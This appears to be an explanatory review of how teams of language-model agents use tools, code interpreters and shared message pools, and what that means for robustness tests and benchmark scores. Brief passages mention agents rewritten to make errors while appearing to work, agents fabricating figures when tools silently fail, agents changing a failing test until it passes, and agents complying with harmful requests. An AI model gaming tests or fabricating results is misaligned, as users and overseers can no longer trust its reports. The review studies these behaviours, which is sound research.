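# Tools and shared message pools in teams of language-model agents, and what they mean for robustness tests

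## What are tools, environments and message pools in a team of AI agents?

A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that calls it repeatedly to pursue a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, describes agents mainly in terms of their tools: memory, a web browser and a computer interface. It refers to these tools, together with the code that connects them to the model, as "scaffolding".

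From 2023 on, developers put several agents on one task as a team, each with its own role. In some teams, the agents only exchange text. In others, they run code, query databases, or read and write a common store of messages. Researchers have tested how well such teams perform when something goes wrong, and the results depend on what the agents in the test could see and do.

### From a prompt to an agent

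The simplest way to make an agent is to describe a job to a language model. In *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a programming team of an analyst, a coder and a tester from a single model. The three differed only in the instruction each received once, at the start, which described its role and duties, the rest of the team, and what the user wanted. Because a language model's output depends on the text that precedes it, different instructions lead the same model to do different work. Dong and colleagues report better results with roles than without them.

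A *prompt-only agent* receives and produces text but cannot call anything outside itself. It can write that it ran the tests and they passed, but it has no way to run them.

Some of a *tool-equipped agent*'s output triggers a program, and the model then reads the result, called an *observation*. The program might be a search engine, a database query or a *code interpreter*, which runs code the agent has written and returns the output or an error message. The *environment* is any state outside the model that the agents can access, such as files, databases and web services.

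### The loop of thought, action and observation

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave tool use the form that most agents still follow. At step *t*, the model chooses its next action *a*ₜ based on its context, *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), which is the record of every observation and action so far. *ReAct* enlarged the set of possible actions *A* with *L*, the whole of language, so that the model could also choose to write a "thought". Unlike a tool call, a thought changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation, but it adds to the context the model uses to choose its next action.

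In their question-answering experiments, the external environment was Wikipedia, and the agent could take three actions: search for a page (which returned its first five sentences), look up a phrase within the page, or finish with an answer. In a typical run, the agent wrote a thought about what to find, searched, received the sentences, wrote a thought about what was still missing, and so on.

Yao and colleagues also ran the same model with thoughts but no actions, then checked by hand 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs of each method on questions that need facts from several pages. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without actions and none of the failures with them. But 23% of the failures with actions came from searches that returned nothing useful, so the tool removed one kind of error and introduced another. Accuracy on these questions was slightly lower with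 the tool (27.4% against 29.4%), while on a second task, checking factual claims, it was higher (60.9% against 56.3%). The sample is small and the model is long out of date.

Yao and colleagues had to show the model a few hand-written examples of the pattern. Developers now train models to call functions directly (Kraishan, 2026, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*), but the loop has hardly changed. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) presents the current version in a few lines of code. On each turn, a surrounding program called the harness gathers the context, the model reads it and names a tool call, and the harness executes the call and appends the result. A reply with no tool call ends the task. The model only writes the request, and the only information it receives about the outcome is the text that the harness appends. If that text is wrong, the model can detect the error only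 from something already in its context or by making another call.

### One task, three teams

A small programming problem shows what each arrangement adds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes a problem that asks for a function to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. In one of the worked examples given with the problem, the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12. Python counts positions from zero, so the numbers at even positions are 5 and 7. Someone who counts from one will pick 8 and 1, discard the 8 because it is even, and get 1. OpenAI's Codex, the model being studied, solved this problem in about 17% of single attempts.

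Suppose that the coder in a team of three counts from one.

In a prompt-only team with *direct messaging*, each message goes from one agent to named recipients. The analyst turns the request into a plan and sends it to the coder, who writes the function and sends it to the tester. The tester then does *simulated testing*, which means it reads the code and predicts, in text, what the function would return for 5, 8, 7, 1, though the program has never run. The tester may arrive at 1 and object, or it may write that the function returns 12 because the request leads a reader to expect 12.

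With a code interpreter, the tester can run the function on the same list and observe that it returns 1, rather than guess. The interpreter can't supply the expected value of 12, which comes from the user's request, also in the tester's context. The tester still has to choose that example and notice the mismatch. If the coder had instead left out a bracket, the interpreter would have returned an error message, and the tester could have seen the problem without an expected value.

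In the last version, the team has no interpreter but has a *shared message pool*, a common store where agents publish messages for the others to read. The analyst publishes the plan, the coder publishes the code, and the tester can read both. Under direct messaging, the plan went only to the coder. Now the tester may notice that the plan and code disagree about how to count. But if the mistake was already in the plan, the two agree, and the pool has shown the mistaken plan to both the coder and the tester instead of the coder alone.

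| | Prompt-only, direct messages | With a code interpreter | With a message pool, no interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst starts with | the request | the request | the request |
| Coder starts with | the request and the plan | the request and the plan | the request, the plan and anything else in the pool |
| Tester judges from | the request and the code | the request, the code and the value the code returned | the request, the code, the plan and anything else in the pool |
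| Coder repairs from | a predicted result | an actual result | a predicted result, plus the pool |

### A source of information and a channel for it

The interpreter gave the team a fact that no model had produced, whereas the message pool only changed who could see what the models had written. In this sense, a tool is a *source* of information and a message pool is a *channel* for it.

Tools and message pools are easy to confuse because both give an agent more to read and some well-known systems have both. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated software company that has a message pool and an Engineer agent that executes code. Confusingly, Hong and colleagues call the pool "the environment". Dong and colleagues' team has a pool, which is called a *blackboard*, an older name for such a workspace, but it has no tool because its tester only simulates testing. The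 original ReAct agent has a tool but no pool, since it works alone. The prompt-only team in the example above has neither.

Other researchers draw a similar distinction. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving machine-written code, classifies techniques by the source of the corrective signal. It puts another model's review in a different class from compiler output or a test run, even when all of them reach the coder as comments on the same program. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that handle retail and airline requests, is stricter. It accepts an observation as evidence against a false statement only if the observation's source is at least as authoritative as the statement's source and the experimenters' interference has not touched it. It never accepts agents' assertions as evidence. By that standard, ten messages in a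 pool agreeing that a function is correct are no stronger evidence than one.

The distinction between tools and message pools blurs in places. An agent can publish a test result to the pool, which then carries outside information that a tool supplied. An agent can also use a tool to open a shared file that may contain only what another agent wrote an hour earlier. For judging whether a team has really checked something, the origin of the information matters more than how an agent received it.

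### Faults, loud and silent

Engineers often test how a system copes with errors by *fault injection*, which means introducing a known error on purpose and watching whether the system notices and repairs it. In a team of agents, the error can be introduced in several places. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, altered the messages that one agent sent, or rewrote its role prompt so that it made errors while appearing to do its job. Another group, He and colleagues, interfered with the tool instead. In one of their cases, an agent asks to change a flight reservation, and the tool reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged.

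*Resilience* is how little a team's performance falls when the fault is present. A team that solves 80 of 100 problems without the fault and 60 with a faulty member has lost 20 percentage points. The drop should be reported with the fault-free score, because a team that solves almost no problems without the fault can't drop much further.

A fault can also be *loud*, meaning that it produces a sign of failure such as an error message, or *silent*, meaning that it looks like a normal result. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built both kinds into a working file system. When an agent tried to open a file it didn't have permission to read, the operating system refused, and the refusal appeared in the agent's context. In another run, the tool returned only half the rows of a table, with no sign that any were missing. The agent added up those rows and reported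 total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

Whether a fault is loud depends partly on the team's tools. The missing bracket is a *syntactic error*, one that breaks the rules of the programming language. In a prompt-only team it stays silent until an agent spots it, but an interpreter makes it loud at once. The miscounted position is a *semantic error*, which means the program runs but does the wrong thing. Even with an interpreter, it stays silent unless someone compares the output with the correct output. A tool therefore makes some of the team's silent mistakes loud, but it also exposes the team to the tool's own mistakes, which can be silent too.

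### How researchers score the result

Many of the studies that put teams of agents to programming report *Pass@1*, the share of problems for which the first program produced passes all the tests. The general measure, in the version that Chen and colleagues introduced, is pass@*k*. For each problem the model writes *n* programs, of which *c* pass. The chance that at least one of *k* programs drawn from these is correct is

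1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Averaging over all problems gives the score. With *k* = 1 the expression reduces to *c*/*n*, the plain proportion of programs that pass.

The problem about odd numbers comes from HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem has hidden tests (7.7 on average) that decide whether a program counts as correct. HumanEval is now only of historical use because models score near the maximum on it. Kadam treats even HumanEval+, an extended version, only as a "legacy anchor" to earlier work.

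Pass@1 suits agents that only write programs, but it is less suitable once agents act, because it measures only the final program and not what happened along the way. Kraishan similarly criticizes scoring agents only by whether they reach the goal, because an agent that never noticed a fault and one that noticed it but could not get around it both count as failures, though they need different remedies.

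### What a test of talking agents leaves open

Suppose a team of prompt-only agents, which only talk, holds up well in a robustness test when one member makes mistakes. What can we infer from that result about agents that act?

The test could be too pessimistic, because agents with an interpreter may catch errors that agents without one overlook. It could also be too optimistic, because agents with tools may accept a wrong tool result that prompt-only agents would never have received. Kraishan writes that once a model calls tools, its mistakes "no longer stay on the page". An objection from another agent, which can be enough to correct a sentence, does not restore a deleted file. The model may also behave differently, since according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* agents often comply with harmful requests that the same model would refuse as a chatbot.

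Existing experiments make this hard to settle because they rarely change only the tool or only the message pool. Huang and colleagues' study includes MetaGPT and Self-collaboration, which were designed around a shared pool, but all the systems in the experiment used direct messaging.

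## How do agents exchange work through a shared message pool?

An agent that publishes to a shared message pool doesn't pick the recipients, so the system has to determine which agents read the message and which act on it. MetaGPT uses subscriptions, Self-collaboration uses a fixed order, and a newer system, LbMAS, uses a language model to choose.

### MetaGPT's chain of documents

Hong and colleagues gave MetaGPT's simulated software company five roles: a Product Manager, an Architect, a Project Manager, an Engineer and a QA (quality assurance) Engineer. Each role has a prompt that sets out its goal and constraints. The Engineer has a tool, and so does the Product Manager, who can search the web. All five follow the ReAct loop.

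The agents work in sequence. The Product Manager turns the user's request into a requirements document with a list of features and "user stories", short statements of what a user wants to do and why. The Architect uses this document to write a design that lists the files, data structures and interfaces the program needs and includes a diagram of how its parts call one another. The Project Manager divides the design into tasks, the Engineer writes the code, and the QA Engineer writes tests for the code.

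Each document has a set format, whereas the agents in earlier teams mostly chatted. Hong and colleagues compare chat to the game of telephone, where a message changes a little each time someone passes it on. They also wanted to prevent idle talk, such as a Product Manager and an Architect greeting each other and asking about lunch. A set format makes omissions easier to spot, because a design with no interface definitions has an obvious gap, but it doesn't ensure that the definitions are correct.

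### Publishing and subscribing

The agents publish these documents to the message pool. The Architect and the Engineer both need the requirements, and can read them there without asking the Product Manager. But an agent that read everything would soon fill its context with irrelevant material, so each agent subscribes to the kinds of message its role requires. For example, the Architect subscribes to the requirements document and can mostly ignore what the QA Engineer writes. An agent starts work only when all the documents it depends on have arrived.

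*Agent Communication*, a documentation page from DeepWisdom, the company behind MetaGPT, describes how MetaGPT's agents exchange messages through a shared pool. Every message carries labels along with its content. `sent_from` gives the sender, `cause_by` gives the action that produced the message (such as writing code), and `send_to` gives the recipients, with everyone as the default. An agent subscribes by listing the actions it will watch. When a message enters the pool, the software delivers it to the agents that watch the action in its `cause_by` label. A tester agent therefore subscribes to code regardless of which agent wrote it, so a developer can replace the coding agent without changing the tester.

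DeepWisdom gives an example with four agents. Agent A splits a request into ten subtasks and publishes a message for each. Agent B does the subtasks, C compiles the results, and D reviews the compilation. B watches the actions of A and D, C watches B's, and D watches C's. D's review therefore goes back to B and the cycle starts again, even though the agents don't address their messages to anyone. The run ends when no agent has a new message to process. If the developer forgot to make B watch D, D would still publish its reviews, but B would never see them, and the run would appear to end normally.

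DeepWisdom's *MultiAgent 101*, a tutorial on building such a team, has a looser rule than Hong and colleagues' for when an agent acts. A single message from any watched action triggers the agent, which then chooses an action, carries it out and publishes the result. If an Engineer needs both the Architect's design and the Project Manager's task list and watches for both, the design will trigger it before the task list exists. The developer can avoid this by having the Engineer watch only for the task list, which the Project Manager can't write until the design is ready.

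An agent's subscriptions don't fully determine what it reads. In DeepWisdom's tutorial, new code triggers the tester, which then writes its tests from every message in its memory. The program includes a disabled line that would give the tester only the latest message.

A pool can also carry messages addressed to a particular agent. In Hong and colleagues' framework, one sample message is a notice to the Architect, by name, that the requirements document is ready. It includes the file's path instead of its text, so the Architect has to open the file and will read whatever it contains by then.

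### A blackboard with a fixed order

The Self-collaboration team that Dong and colleagues built needs no subscriptions, because the analyst goes first, then the coder, then the tester. Their algorithm treats the job as a series of stages. At stage *t*, the program fetches from the blackboard the earlier outputs *E* that this stage depends on, and the model produces

*s*ₜ = arg max P(*s* | *E*, *R*, *x*),

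where *x* is the user's request and *R* is the role instruction for the agent at that stage. In words, the model writes the most probable text given the request, its role and the earlier work. The program then adds *s*ₜ to the blackboard. If the stage was coding, the new code also replaces the team's current answer. When the tester finds a problem, the work returns to the coder. The loop ends when the tester is satisfied or when the team reaches a limit, which Dong and colleagues set at four interactions.

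In one HumanEval example, the analyst broke the problem into subtasks and the coder wrote a function from the plan. The tester objected to a line that turned a list into a set and back again, because the conversion would delete repeated elements. The coder removed the line and the tester approved the new version, but no agent ran the code.

Most of the benefit came from the first interaction. A GPT-3.5 coder working alone solved 45.1% of HumanEval problems. The team solved 60.4% with one interaction, 62.2% with two, and 63.5% with four. Each agent exchanges work only with its neighbor in the sequence, so direct messages could carry much the same material as this blackboard.

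### Choosing agents by what is on the board

In the blackboard systems of 1980s AI, several independent programs, each expert in one thing, read and wrote partial solutions in a common store, and a control unit decided which program to run next. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, rebuilt this design with language models. They present their system, LbMAS, as the first blackboard-based team of language-model agents. Self-collaboration used a blackboard two years earlier, but without a control unit.

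For each question, LbMAS writes prompts for a few expert agents in relevant fields. They join five standing agents: a planner, a critic, a conflict-resolver, a cleaner and a decider. In each round the control unit, itself a language model, reads the question, the blackboard and a description of every agent, and selects the agents that will act. Each selected agent reads the whole board and adds a message. If the conflict-resolver finds two messages that contradict each other, the agents that wrote them can debate in a private part of the board and then post revised messages. The cleaner deletes redundant or useless messages.

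The run ends when the decider gives an answer. If the decider hasn't answered after four rounds, every agent proposes an answer and the system takes the one most similar to the rest.

Agents in LbMAS communicate only through the blackboard and have no memory of their own, so when the cleaner deletes a message, every agent loses it. Han and Zhang gave the agents no code interpreter or other tools, which makes LbMAS a team of prompt-only agents with a shared message pool.

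### Counting links and readers

If every agent in a team of five can message every other agent directly, the team has 5 × 4 = 20 directed links. With a shared message pool, it needs five connections, one per agent, plus the subscriptions. For a team of ten, there are 90 direct links without a pool, or 10 connections plus the subscriptions with one.

This count makes the pool look more efficient than it is, because most of the work is in reading messages. If each of the five agents publishes one message and the other four all read it, there are 20 readings, as many as if each agent had written to the other four directly. Only subscriptions reduce that number. If each message interests two agents, there are 10 readings. A team that works in a fixed order, like the one in Self-collaboration, doesn't need 20 links even without a pool.

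The pool saves agents from writing or requesting the same information repeatedly. The Product Manager publishes the requirements once, and an agent that starts late can catch up without interrupting anyone. The pool also gives all the agents and the developer a common record of what the team has produced.

The same features also create risks, because the more the pool holds, the more irrelevant text an agent may have to read. Han and Zhang tested this by having the cleaner mark redundant messages without deleting them. Accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points on MMLU (a test of general knowledge), 0.5 on GPQA (difficult science questions) and 1.6 on MATH (competition mathematics). All three drops are small. The largest, on MATH, amounts to eight questions out of 500.

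Entries can also become outdated. If the coder publishes a corrected program while the tester is still reading the old one, the tester's report will describe a bug that no longer exists. DeepWisdom's message format records who sent a message and which action produced it, but has no label for marking it as outdated. A developer who wants agents to ignore old versions has to add a way to do that separately.

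Finally, many agents can read the same entry. As with the analyst's mistaken plan in the earlier example, a mistake in MetaGPT's requirements document can reach the Architect, the Project Manager and the Engineer.

### Do pools and structured messages help?

The best-known evidence comes from Hong and colleagues, who compared MetaGPT with ChatDev, an earlier system in which agents develop software through dialogue. They drew up 70 software tasks, such as small games and data visualizations, and compared the systems on seven picked at random. People rated the resulting programs for "executability" from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless). ChatDev averaged 2.25, while MetaGPT averaged 3.67 even without its mechanism for running and repairing code.

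That is a large gap, and MetaGPT was also faster (503 seconds against 762) and wrote longer programs (195 lines against 78). But people had to correct the programs by hand almost as often, 2.25 times per program against 2.5. With only seven tasks, a couple of atypical programs could shift any of these averages. More importantly, ChatDev and MetaGPT differ in their roles, workflows, message formats and channels, and we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences produced the gap.

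Hong and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing roles from the system to see what those roles contributed. They measured the average result on two tasks.

| Roles present | Executability (1–4) | Corrections by hand | Lines of code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | 83 | $0.92 |
| Engineer, Product Manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | 112 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, Product Manager, Architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | 143 | $1.20 |
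| Engineer, Product Manager, Project Manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | 205 | $1.25 |
| Engineer, Product Manager, Architect, Project Manager | 4.0 | 2.5 | 191 | $1.39 |

Teams with more roles needed fewer corrections, and the full team did best. The scores are hard to interpret because the full team's programs were rated flawless but still needed 2.5 corrections on average. Removing a role also removes its document and at least one call to the model. The Architect may therefore help because it gives the Engineer a design to work from, and that design might help just as much if the Architect sent it directly to the Engineer instead of through the pool.

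Dong and colleagues did more to separate these explanations. Adding only the analyst to the coder raised the HumanEval score from 45.1% to 54.9%, adding only the tester raised it to 56.8%, and adding both gave the 63.5% above. They then removed the role-playing from the instructions but kept the analysis, coding and testing stages. This version scored 60.0%, against 64.4% with roles (they left out four problems for this comparison, which is why the score with roles is slightly higher than 63.5%). Most of the improvement over a lone coder therefore seems to come from splitting the work into stages.

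Extra attempts alone don't explain the team's higher score. In another experiment, where the model received more information about each problem, Dong and colleagues repeatedly asked a single model to improve its code. It scored 55.5%, slightly below the 57.3% it got without the revisions, while the full team scored 74.4%. They never tested the team without the blackboard, so these scores don't show how much the blackboard contributed.

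Workflow also affects program length and running time within MetaGPT. In *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation*, Ha, Kien and colleagues (2025) used the framework to build 11 small applications under three ways of organizing a software project. Waterfall goes through the stages once, the V-model pairs each stage with its own tests, and agile repeats the whole cycle in short rounds. They used four language models, for a total of 132 runs. The median program had 475 lines under waterfall, 578 under agile and 934 under the V-model. The median running time ranged from about two minutes under waterfall to seven and a half under agile.

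Quality also differed, but the evidence is weaker. When people tested the software, the median failure rate was 40% for agile, 90% for the V-model and 100% for waterfall. The effect of workflow on failures only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.041), and Ha and colleagues call agile's advantage tentative. Some roles also changed with the workflow. Still, if reorganizing the work within one framework can change the results this much, workflow may explain much of the difference between MetaGPT and ChatDev.

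The pool's effect is easier to isolate in LbMAS, because its agents have no tools. Across six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, LbMAS averaged 81.7%. Chateval, a system of debating agents, averaged 80.6%, and a single model (Qwen-2.5-72b) that reasoned step by step averaged 80.1%. On MATH, the single model scored higher than LbMAS, 76.4% to 72.8%. Han and Zhang had randomly assigned each LbMAS agent either Qwen or Llama-3.1-70b, which was worse at mathematics. LbMAS scored 78.6% when every agent used Qwen and 58.4% when every agent used Llama, below the 62.2% that Llama scored alone. The margins between LbMAS and the alternatives were small, and the choice of model affected scores more than the pool did.

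The savings were more impressive. Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and providers usually charge by the token. On MATH, LbMAS used 4.7 million tokens, Chateval used 5.5 million, and two systems that first search for a good workflow used 13 and 17 million. One less accurate system used only 2.2 million. LbMAS's control unit mainly saves money. When Han and Zhang removed it and let agents decide for themselves whether to respond, accuracy changed by about half a point or less on the three tests they tried, but token use rose to between 3 and 4.5 times as much.

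*ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system for competitive programming, divides the blackboard into four parts: a precise statement of the problem, candidate strategies, tests and failed inputs, and possible repairs. Each agent reads and writes particular parts. Monte Carlo tree search selects which draft to develop next, and an input that broke one draft stays on the blackboard as a test for others. ARIADNE solved an average of 29.7% of problems at the first attempt across four models and four problem sets, compared with 17.7% for CodeSim, the best competing system.

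Wei and colleagues tested how much the search contributed. On APPS, one of the problem sets, ARIADNE with GPT-4o solved 41.3% of problems. It solved 34.7% with the simplest search, which takes the best-looking step each time and never goes back, while CodeSim solved 18.0%. Most of ARIADNE's advantage over CodeSim therefore comes from something other than the search. The blackboard may be responsible, but Wei and colleagues kept it in every version, so its effect can't be separated from that of the way ARIADNE's agents generate tests, run code and repair it.

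None of these studies isolated the effect of the pool. That would require keeping the same models, roles, documents and order of work, and changing only whether documents go into a pool or straight to named agents. Han and Zhang come closest to acknowledging this gap by listing a comparison of a shared pool with separate agent memories as future work.

### Task lists, mailboxes and shared files

Agent products now combine several communication channels. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. One session acts as the lead and starts others as teammates, each with its own context. Teammates do not receive the lead's conversation history, so the lead has to put whatever they need in their starting instructions. They also all load the project's file of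 standing instructions, so anything written there reaches every teammate.

The team coordinates through a shared task list. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and can depend on other tasks. A teammate can't claim a task until the tasks it depends on are completed, which is similar to MetaGPT's rule about prerequisites. If two teammates try to claim the same task at once, a file lock ensures that only one of them gets it. However, Anthropic warns that teammates sometimes finish a task without marking it as completed, which blocks the tasks that depend on it until someone notices.

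Messages, by contrast, go directly to named recipients. Each agent has a mailbox file where Claude Code writes messages from other agents. There is no broadcast, so an agent must send a separate message to each recipient. If Claude Code can't write to the mailbox, the sender gets an error, but a message with false content is delivered normally.

Claude Code also tells the recipient that a message came from another agent and not from the user, and an agent can't give permission on the user's behalf. A teammate that has to plan before editing sends its plan to the lead for approval, but Claude Code approves the plan automatically, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks.

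Teammates can also exchange work through the project's files, by reading what others have written. This channel is the easiest to damage, because two teammates editing the same file can overwrite each other's work. Anthropic advises giving each teammate different files, and using a single session when the work involves many dependencies or repeated edits to one file. For people who run parallel sessions themselves, it suggests Git worktrees, which are separate working copies of one code repository.

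## What does running code tell an agent that reading it does not?

A message pool passes on only what agents have written. An agent that runs a program also receives something no agent wrote, either an error message or a computed value. How much this helps depends on the kind of mistake in the program and on whether anyone has supplied a correct answer to check the value against.

### One function, two mistakes

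Suppose a user asks for a function that counts the zeros in a list. A correct version in Python is:

```python
def count_zeros(numbers):
    count = 0
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        if numbers[i] == 0:
            count = count + 1
    return count
```

For a list of three items, the loop visits positions 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the coder either leaves out the colon at the end of the `for` line or writes `range(len(numbers) - 1)`, which makes the loop skip the last item. The second mistake resembles an example in *Faults, Errors, Failures*, a university lecture on software testing (Praphamontripong, 2026), where the loop skips the first item.

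A model that only reads the code may find either mistake. It can find the early stop without trying any particular list, because the `- 1` is in the text. But its verdict is a prediction of how the code will behave, and if it writes that the function works, the coder can't tell whether it read the code carefully.

An interpreter always catches the missing colon. Python checks the grammar of a whole file before running any of it, so the agent gets a syntax error and a line number whatever input it planned to use. The early stop produces no such error. If the agent calls the function on the list 0, 4, 6, it gets 1, which is correct. On 4, 6, 0 it gets 0, which is wrong, but nothing in the output indicates the mistake.

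A test adds the missing comparison by pairing an input with an expected result. A test that calls the function on 4, 6, 0 and expects 1 will fail and expose the silent fault, but one that uses 0, 4, 6 will pass and leave the fault undetected.

Some semantic errors stop the program even without a test. If the coder had written `+ 1` instead of `- 1`, the loop would have gone one step too far and tried to read an item that doesn't exist, so Python would have stopped with an error on every list. The `- 1` loop is also off by one, but Python runs it without an error.

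### From a fault to a repair

Software testers have a precise account of when a test exposes a fault. It has four conditions:

- *Reachability*: the test executes the faulty code.
- *Infection*: executing it puts the program into an incorrect state, such as a variable with the wrong value.
- *Propagation*: the incorrect state makes the output or the final state incorrect.
- *Revealability*: the test checks the part that is incorrect.

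The table shows how far along this chain five different tests of the function with the early stop get.

| Test | Reached | Infected | Propagated | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls another function in the same file | no | no | no | no |
| Empty list, expects 0 | yes | no | no | no |
| 0, 4, 6, expects 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4, 6, 0, expects any whole number | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4, 6, 0, expects 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

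With an empty list, the correct and faulty loops both do nothing. With 0, 4, 6, the faulty program leaves the loop before the last item, so its state is briefly wrong, but the count is still right because the last item isn't a zero. With 4, 6, 0, the count is wrong, and the test fails only if it checks for the right count.

For a team of agents we need a fifth condition, which is that the agent acts on the report. An agent can ignore a failed test, "repair" a line that was fine, or change the test until it passes. Because each step requires the ones before it, the chance that a test leads to a repair is a product:

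Pr(repair) = Pr(*R*) × Pr(*I* | *R*) × Pr(*P* | *I*) × Pr(*V* | *P*) × Pr(*A* | *V*),

where *R*, *I*, *P* and *V* stand for the four conditions in order, *A* means that the agent repairs the fault, and the bar means "given". If any factor is close to zero, improving the others achieves little. A syntax error bypasses the middle of the chain, since the interpreter reports it before any test can run.

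In *Ripples of a Mutation*, Du, Palepu and Jones (2024) measured the four conditions in ordinary software. They planted more than 43,000 small faults in ten Java projects and tracked 1.1 million runs of tests written by the projects' developers. The fault most similar to the early stop is one that shifts a boundary, for instance by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". Among the runs that reached such a fault, only 29.4% showed an infection and 26.0% failed. Du and colleagues took their first measurement when the altered piece of code finished, so they would probably have missed a difference that existed only inside a loop.

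By contrast, deleting a call to another piece of code made the program's state incorrect in 59.1% of the runs that reached the deletion. The incorrect state usually reached the test, but only 14.0% of the runs failed, because few tests checked for it. Detecting deleted calls therefore requires better checks, rather than the better inputs needed to catch boundary faults.

Running more tests helps only if the tests differ. If each test had a 26% chance of exposing a boundary fault, independently of the others, ten tests would expose it 95% of the time. But if all ten used lists ending in a nonzero number, none would expose the early stop.

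Du and colleagues found that in 25% to 53% of failing runs, depending on the project, the altered code ended abnormally, often by crashing, before the test could check anything. These failures didn't depend on the test's expected result, so an agent with an interpreter but no tests could catch many of the faults if it tried a suitable input.

### When the coder writes its own tests

A user's request rarely comes with a full set of tests, so an agent usually has to write them. If the same agent wrote the code, its tests can repeat its mistake. Suppose the coder misread the request and thought the last item was an end marker that should not be counted. It would write the early stop on purpose, then write a test that calls the function on 4, 6, 0 and expects 0. The test would pass, but this would show only that the code matches the coder's reading of the request.

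The same thing can happen without a misreading, because the model has its own code in its context when it writes the tests. If it works out the expected value by following its own loop, it will write down whatever the loop returns. It may also leave out inputs that the code fails to handle.

*AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tries to prevent this by splitting the work. A programmer agent writes the code, and a test designer agent writes tests from the request without seeing the code. The designer is prompted to cover ordinary cases, edge cases (unusual inputs such as an empty list) and very large inputs. A third "agent", which is just a Python script, runs the tests and returns any errors to the programmer.

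Huang and colleagues counted a test as accurate if the benchmark's own reference solution passed it. When one GPT-3.5 agent wrote the code and then the tests, 61.0% of its tests for HumanEval were accurate, compared with 87.8% when a separate agent designed the tests. The single agent's tests were also weaker on reachability, executing 72.5% of the reference solution's lines rather than 87.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that existing code biases the tests, but also that doing two jobs may distract a single agent. Their comparison can't separate these explanations. Even with a separate test designer, both agents used the same model and read the same request, so an ambiguous sentence could mislead them in the same way.

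AgentCoder also compares reading code with running it more directly than most papers do. Huang and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured Pass@1 on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems.

| Team (GPT-3.5) | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer alone | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Programmer reads the designer's tests but runs nothing | 64.0% | 62.3% |
| Script runs only the examples given in the problem | 64.6% | 69.3% |
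| Script runs the designer's tests | 79.9% | 89.9% |

Reading the designer's tests added 3 points on HumanEval, while running them added almost 19. Repeated attempts could explain part of that gap, since the full system had up to five rounds of repair, but it had already reached 74.4% after one round. Running the two or three examples in each problem did little better than reading the designer's tests, so the large gain needed both an interpreter and good tests.

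### Why MetaGPT gained from execution and Self-collaboration did not

Results from MetaGPT and Self-collaboration, the two best-known teams of that period, conflict on whether agents benefit from running code. These results, like AgentCoder's, are dated because they come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They still matter because later work often cites them as evidence for or against giving agents an interpreter.

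Hong and colleagues added execution to MetaGPT after finding that its agents overlooked errors when they only reviewed code. With this addition, called *executable feedback*, the Engineer agent writes code, then writes and runs tests for it. If a test fails, the Engineer checks the code against the requirements and the design, revises it and runs the tests again, with at most three retries.

Executable feedback raised Pass@1 by 4.2 points on HumanEval, to 85.9%, and by 5.4 points on MBPP, to 87.7%. On the seven larger software tasks, manual corrections fell from 2.25 to 0.83 per program, while token use rose about 27%, from 24,613 to 31,255. The executability rating rose only slightly, from 3.67 to 3.75 out of 4.

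The fall in corrections makes sense given the mistakes people had to correct. Hong and colleagues list failed imports, wrong class names and incomplete file paths, and most such mistakes stop a program as soon as it reaches them. Running the code therefore exposes them to the Engineer, even if its tests are poor.

The gain on HumanEval is less certain. In a separate test, Hong and colleagues ran GPT-4 alone on HumanEval five times under each of several settings. It averaged 72.4% when they used its raw response and 81.2% when they first extracted the code. The five runs with extraction ranged from 78.7% to 82.9%, a spread as wide as the gain from executable feedback. The gain on MBPP was measured on more problems (427 against 164) and amounts to about 23 of them, so it is harder to attribute to chance.

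Dong and colleagues had Self-collaboration's tester only simulate testing so that the agents would not depend on outside software. They then tried adding a compiler, which ran the code on the examples from HumanEval and passed the results to the tester for its report. Pass@1 rose from 63.5% to 64.6%, a gain of two problems. On HumanEval-ET, which has the same problems but over 100 more tests for each, it fell from 51.9% to 50.0%, a loss of three problems.

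Dong and colleagues suggest that the tester could already resolve some of the mistakes without the compiler. That is plausible, since adding the tester to a lone coder had raised the score by almost 12 points. But most of the errors they traced to the tester were ones that running the code should help with. The tester often asked for extra error handling, and the revised program then stopped with an error where the benchmark expected a value.

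The choice of tests probably matters more. Self-collaboration's compiler ran only HumanEval's own examples, whereas MetaGPT's Engineer wrote new tests. HumanEval's examples tend to be ordinary cases, so a function that mishandles a boundary can pass them all, and the tester can then cite that result when approving it. HumanEval-ET adds tests for edge cases that these examples miss. AgentCoder's results fit this explanation, because running the problem's examples raised its HumanEval-ET score from 52.4% to only 55.5%, while running the test designer's tests raised it to 77.4%.

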